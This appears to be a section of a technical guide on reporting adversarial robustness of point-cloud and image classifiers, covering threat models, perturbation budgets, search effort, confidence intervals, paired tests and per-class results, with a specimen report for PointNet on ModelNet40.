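These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as certain systems in education and employment, and the later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

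Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards will fill the gap in time. They propose combining general principles with standards for each field, and creating a shared collection of tests that providers can keep up to date. Every assessment would specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. For a point-cloud classifier, it could specify that accuracy must stay stable when up to 50 of 1,024 points are removed.

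Until standards set a pass mark for robustness, a report has to give enough detail for readers to apply their own. Software cannot provide one. The "compliance mapping" to the AI Act in Talluri's testing tool, for example, can only show which test relates to which duty.

### Threat model and budget

A robustness report should state a threat model, which specifies the allowed edits, the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows. Without one, nobody can check a claim of robustness. Developers who claim only that a network is "robust to missing data" can dismiss any damaging removal as too large or too unnatural. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a value secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it, as with an encryption key.

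A report should also justify its choice of attacker. Tamponi and colleagues give self-driving cars as a case where protection against attacks is crucial, while Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm such cars. Both could be right, since a rare attack can still do great harm, but readers won't see this disagreement if the report assumes an attacker without explaining why.

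The report should state the budget both as a count and as a fraction of the input. Fifty points is 4.9% of a standard ModelNet40 cloud but 0.5% of the clouds in PointCert's experiments, so a count alone is misleading. A fraction alone is just as misleading, because 1% of a driving scan can be enough points to erase a whole object. For images, the report should also specify whether the count refers to whole pixels or single colour values.

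If the budget is too large, the original label may no longer be correct. Carlini's *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* found this problem in DEEPSEC, a 2019 toolkit for comparing attacks and defences. Some of its tests let every colour value change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn any image into uniform grey. For point removal, the safeguard is to show people a sample of the damaged clouds and report how many they still recognise.

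### Random and searched results at every budget

A report should plot accuracy against perturbation budget, starting at zero, because results at a single budget can hide where a classifier fails and can reverse a ranking. The full curve can also reveal mistakes in the evaluation. In one DEEPSEC test on handwritten digits, an attack succeeded less often with a perturbation limit of 0.6 than with a limit of 0.2. The attack must have been faulty, because every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one.

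The random test and the search should use the same classifier, inputs, edits and budgets. Otherwise the gap between their results may come from a difference in one of these. Current studies of pixel attacks leave out the random test.

For the random test, the report should state the distribution and the number of draws per input. The number of draws limits how low a failure rate the test can establish for each input, by the rule of three.

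The report should plot certified accuracy on the same graph if a proof exists for that exact classifier. If the only certificate is for a voting version of the classifier, the report should present it as a result for a different system. If the classifier can abstain, the graph should have another line showing how often it does, because a classifier can avoid errors by abstaining.

### Search effort

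A report should state the code, the number of steps and restarts, and the time limit used for each attack. The attack's name alone is little evidence of a test's strength, because implementations differ. JSMA, an early attack that ranks pixels by their gradients, succeeded on 76% of images in DEEPSEC's version and 95% in the official one, according to Carlini. Running the attack on a network known to be weak is a simple way to catch a faulty implementation.

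The report should also show whether the attack's search had converged. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack succeeds on no additional inputs. They don't consider 100 steps a natural limit, since almost no realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

A report that uses several attacks should state the per-input minimum over them. DEEPSEC instead averaged over attacks and even over threat models. A robustness of 60% then described an attacker who, unlike real attackers, picks an $\ell_\infty$ budget half the time, an $\ell_2$ budget 45% of the time and an $\ell_0$ budget 5% of the time, and then picks an attack at random.

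Tests of different attacks must also use the same inputs. DEEPSEC tested defended networks only with changed images that had already fooled an undefended network, so each attack was tested on a different set. Against one defence, an attack called LLC had a 39% success rate, while its stronger relative ILLC had 16.3%. But LLC's rate was based on 134 images and ILLC's on 1,000, so LLC caused about 52 errors and ILLC 163.

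### Sampling error

Evaluators often test a few hundred inputs because searches are slow. If $n$ randomly sampled inputs give an accuracy of $\hat p$, an approximate 95% interval for the accuracy on all such inputs is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For PointNet's 17.9% on 200 objects, this is ±5.3 percentage points, or 12.6% to 23.2%.

The formula fails close to 0% and 100%. VoxNet scored 0% on its 200 ModelNet40 objects, for which the formula gives an interval of no width at all. Yet if 1% of all objects could survive the search, a sample of 200 would contain none of them 13% of the time. The *Wilson interval* handles such cases better. With $z = 1.96$, it is

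$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives 0% to 1.9% for VoxNet, and 13.2% to 23.8% for PointNet.

Both intervals describe accuracy under one search, and no sampling formula accounts for errors that the search missed. The 200 objects therefore support only a range of 0% to about 24% for PointNet's worst-case accuracy.

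At five seconds per object, testing the full ModelNet40 test set of 2,468 objects would have taken only about 3.4 hours and narrowed the interval around 17.9% to ±1.5 points.

Results also vary between runs on the same inputs. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of a simple gradient attack 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs of that attack could easily differ by ten points by chance. The pixel attack GRS varies much less. On five ImageNet networks with 50 changed pixels, its standard deviation over three runs was 0.2 to 0.5 points. A report should give the spread across runs, because readers cannot guess how much the results of its attack vary.

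Chowdhury and colleagues note that earlier point-cloud corruption suites report single figures without significance tests. To support a claim that two networks are equally good, they used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test rarely finds one even when it exists. After retraining, RIConv++ and PointMLP both averaged 82.3% on corrupted clouds, and the equivalence test ruled out a gap of more than two percentage points.

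### Comparing two attacks on the same inputs

Separate confidence intervals are a poor way to compare two attacks that ran on the same inputs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the XCiT network on 1,000 ImageNet images with up to 50 changed pixels. Its accuracy was 28.4% under the standard ensemble and 26.4% under GRS. The 95% intervals are ±2.8 and ±2.7 points, so each includes the other attack's result. A test that treats the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.32, meaning that equally strong attacks would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

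But the results are not independent. Some images are easy for both attacks and others are hard for both, as these counts show:

| | Correct under GRS | Wrong under GRS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under the ensemble | 234 | 50 |
| Wrong under the ensemble | 30 | 686 |

The 920 images on which the attacks agree cannot show which one is stronger. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 80. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these images would be as likely to fall to one as to the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ images broken only by the first attack and $c$ only by the second, the exact two-sided p-value is

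$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

when $b$ and $c$ differ, and 1 when they are equal. Here $b = 50$ and $c = 30$, so $p$ is about 0.03. The same two-point difference now counts as moderate evidence that GRS is stronger on this network.

The accuracies alone are not enough to run this test. If the attacks had disagreed on 400 images, split 210 to 190, the difference would still be two points but $p$ would be about 0.34. Reports should therefore print $b$ and $c$, or release the result for every input.

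A report should also state how many comparisons it made. Across 18 comparisons, chance would produce about one p-value below 0.05. The paper reports eight significant results in favour of GRS and one in favour of the ensemble, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern but could explain a single borderline result. The attack settings were chosen on separate images, so GRS could not gain an unfair advantage from settings tuned on the test images.

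Large differences do not need a paired test. PointNet's accuracy was 79.4% after random removal and 17.9% after the search, a gap of 61.5 points. Even if the two tests had used different samples of 200 objects, the 95% interval for the gap would be only about ±8 points.

### Results by class

An overall score can hide a class that fails almost completely. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits a robustness score by class for 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_2$ changes and five ImageNet networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. "Cat" was the weakest class for 13 of the CIFAR-10 networks and "dog" for the other four. One network scored more than ten times as high on trucks as on dogs. Two of the ImageNet networks scored zero on at least one class.

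These scores are not proofs, although Shah and colleagues describe them as certified. For each image, the method takes the network's confidence in the correct label, subtracts its confidence in the most likely other label, and multiplies by about 1.25. Misclassified images score zero. The method treats the score as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error.

Confidence depends on a "temperature", a constant that divides the network's raw outputs. Changing the temperature doesn't change any predicted label, so the distance from an image to the nearest error stays the same. Yet retuning it raised the overall score of one ImageNet network from 0.280 to 0.575. At a temperature close to zero, the score would approach 1.25 for every correctly labelled image, no matter how fragile the network is.

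The scores are therefore better evidence of where networks are confident than of where they are robust. A class score of zero probably means that the network mislabels nearly all of that class even when the images are unaltered. That is a reason to report each class's accuracy on unaltered inputs next to its accuracy under attack. Other studies that Shah and colleagues cite found that accuracy under attack differed between classes by more than 30 points.

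Per-class results need many more inputs than an overall result. Two hundred ModelNet40 objects give an average of five per class, and an accuracy of 50% measured on five objects is uncertain by over 40 points either way. The full test set has about 62 objects per class on average, which reduces the uncertainty to about 12 points.

Picking out the weakest class also tends to understate its accuracy. If all 40 classes had a true accuracy of 50% and 62 test objects each, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 36% by chance. A report that names a weakest class should confirm it on new objects, or at least show that the same class is weakest in repeated tests, as "cat" was.

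### A specimen report for PointNet on ModelNet40

The tables below put Wicker and Kwiatkowska's results for PointNet into this form. The intervals are Wilson intervals that assume 200 objects.

| Points removed (of 2,048) | Accuracy, random removal | 95% interval | Accuracy, search | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 76.6–87.1 | 82.5% | 76.6–87.1 |
| 512 (25%) | 79.4% | 73.3–84.4 | 17.9% | 13.2–23.8 |
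| 1,024 (50%) | 78.2% | 72.0–83.4 | 4.1% | 2.1–7.8 |
| 1,536 (75%) | 74.3% | 67.8–79.9 | 0% | 0–1.9 |
| 1,946 (95%) | 35.9% | 29.6–42.8 | 0% | 0–1.9 |

| Item | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | PointNet, retrained for 50 epochs; code released | Variation between training runs |
| Threat model | Removal only; any wrong label counts; attacker can read the weights | Nothing |
| Test objects | 200 from the test set | How they were chosen; the exact number behind each percentage |
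| Random test | One removal order per object, scored up to the first error | Repeated draws; failure rate of each object |
| Search | Iterative Salience Occlusion, 5 seconds per object | Variation between runs; results with more time |
| Per-input minimum | None | A second search on the same network and objects |
| Certified accuracy | None | A lower bound above 0% |
| Recognition by people | None | The share of damaged clouds that people still recognise |
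| Results by class | None | Accuracy for each class, intact and damaged |

The exact number of objects is uncertain because 17.9% cannot be a share of 200 objects, where each object accounts for 0.5 percentage points. Wicker and Kwiatkowska may have read the values off a smoothed curve or left some objects out. The effect on the intervals is probably small, but reporting counts as well as percentages would show how many objects were used.

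Other published results, such as Zheng and colleagues' 44.3% or PointCert's 79%, cannot replace the missing ones because they are for different classifiers, budgets and cloud sizes.

New tests could fill several gaps with little computation. PointNet classifies about 1,000 clouds per second when each has 1,024 points. If it runs at half that speed on clouds twice as large, testing a hundred random removals for each of the 2,468 test objects would take about eight minutes per budget.

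Worst-case accuracy can also be computed exactly when only one point may be removed. Removing a point can change the prediction only if that point is critical, and a typical cloud has about 475 critical points. Testing each one on every object would take about 40 minutes. Checking whether people recognise the damaged clouds would take longer because it needs volunteers.

### Which decisions the two figures inform

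A robustness report should include average-case accuracy, even though PointNet's random results made it look safer than it is, because some decisions depend on it. Suppose a factory uses PointNet to sort parts, and dust removes a random quarter of the points from each scan. If the specimen's figures applied there, the network would misplace about 206 parts in every thousand, compared with 175 for clean scans. The factory can weigh those 31 extra errors against the price of a better scanner. The worst-case accuracy of at most 17.9% doesn't help with this decision, because dust removes points at random instead of targeting the critical points.

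Suppose that the same network runs a recycling machine that pays customers according to the object they insert. Customers gain from certain errors, and they can cover parts of an object, try again, and share what works. The 79.4% is therefore little help in predicting how often the machine will pay too much. The search result is the better guide, although customers may find it hard to hide exactly the points found by the search. That result is a reason to add a second check, such as weighing the object, before relying on the label.

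Worst-case results also matter when nobody attacks the system but the natural damage to its inputs is poorly understood. Carlini and colleagues argue that when a strong search for failures finds none, this is evidence that the system is safe under conditions that random tests did not include.

Average-case accuracy also helps explain a low worst-case accuracy. With 75% of the points removed, PointNet's accuracy is 0% when the search chooses the points and 74.3% when they are chosen at random, so a typical quarter of the points contains enough information to recognise most objects. With 95% removed, accuracy is only 35.9% even under random removal. At that budget, a worst-case accuracy of 0% is little evidence of weaknesses particular to the network, because so little of the object is left to classify.
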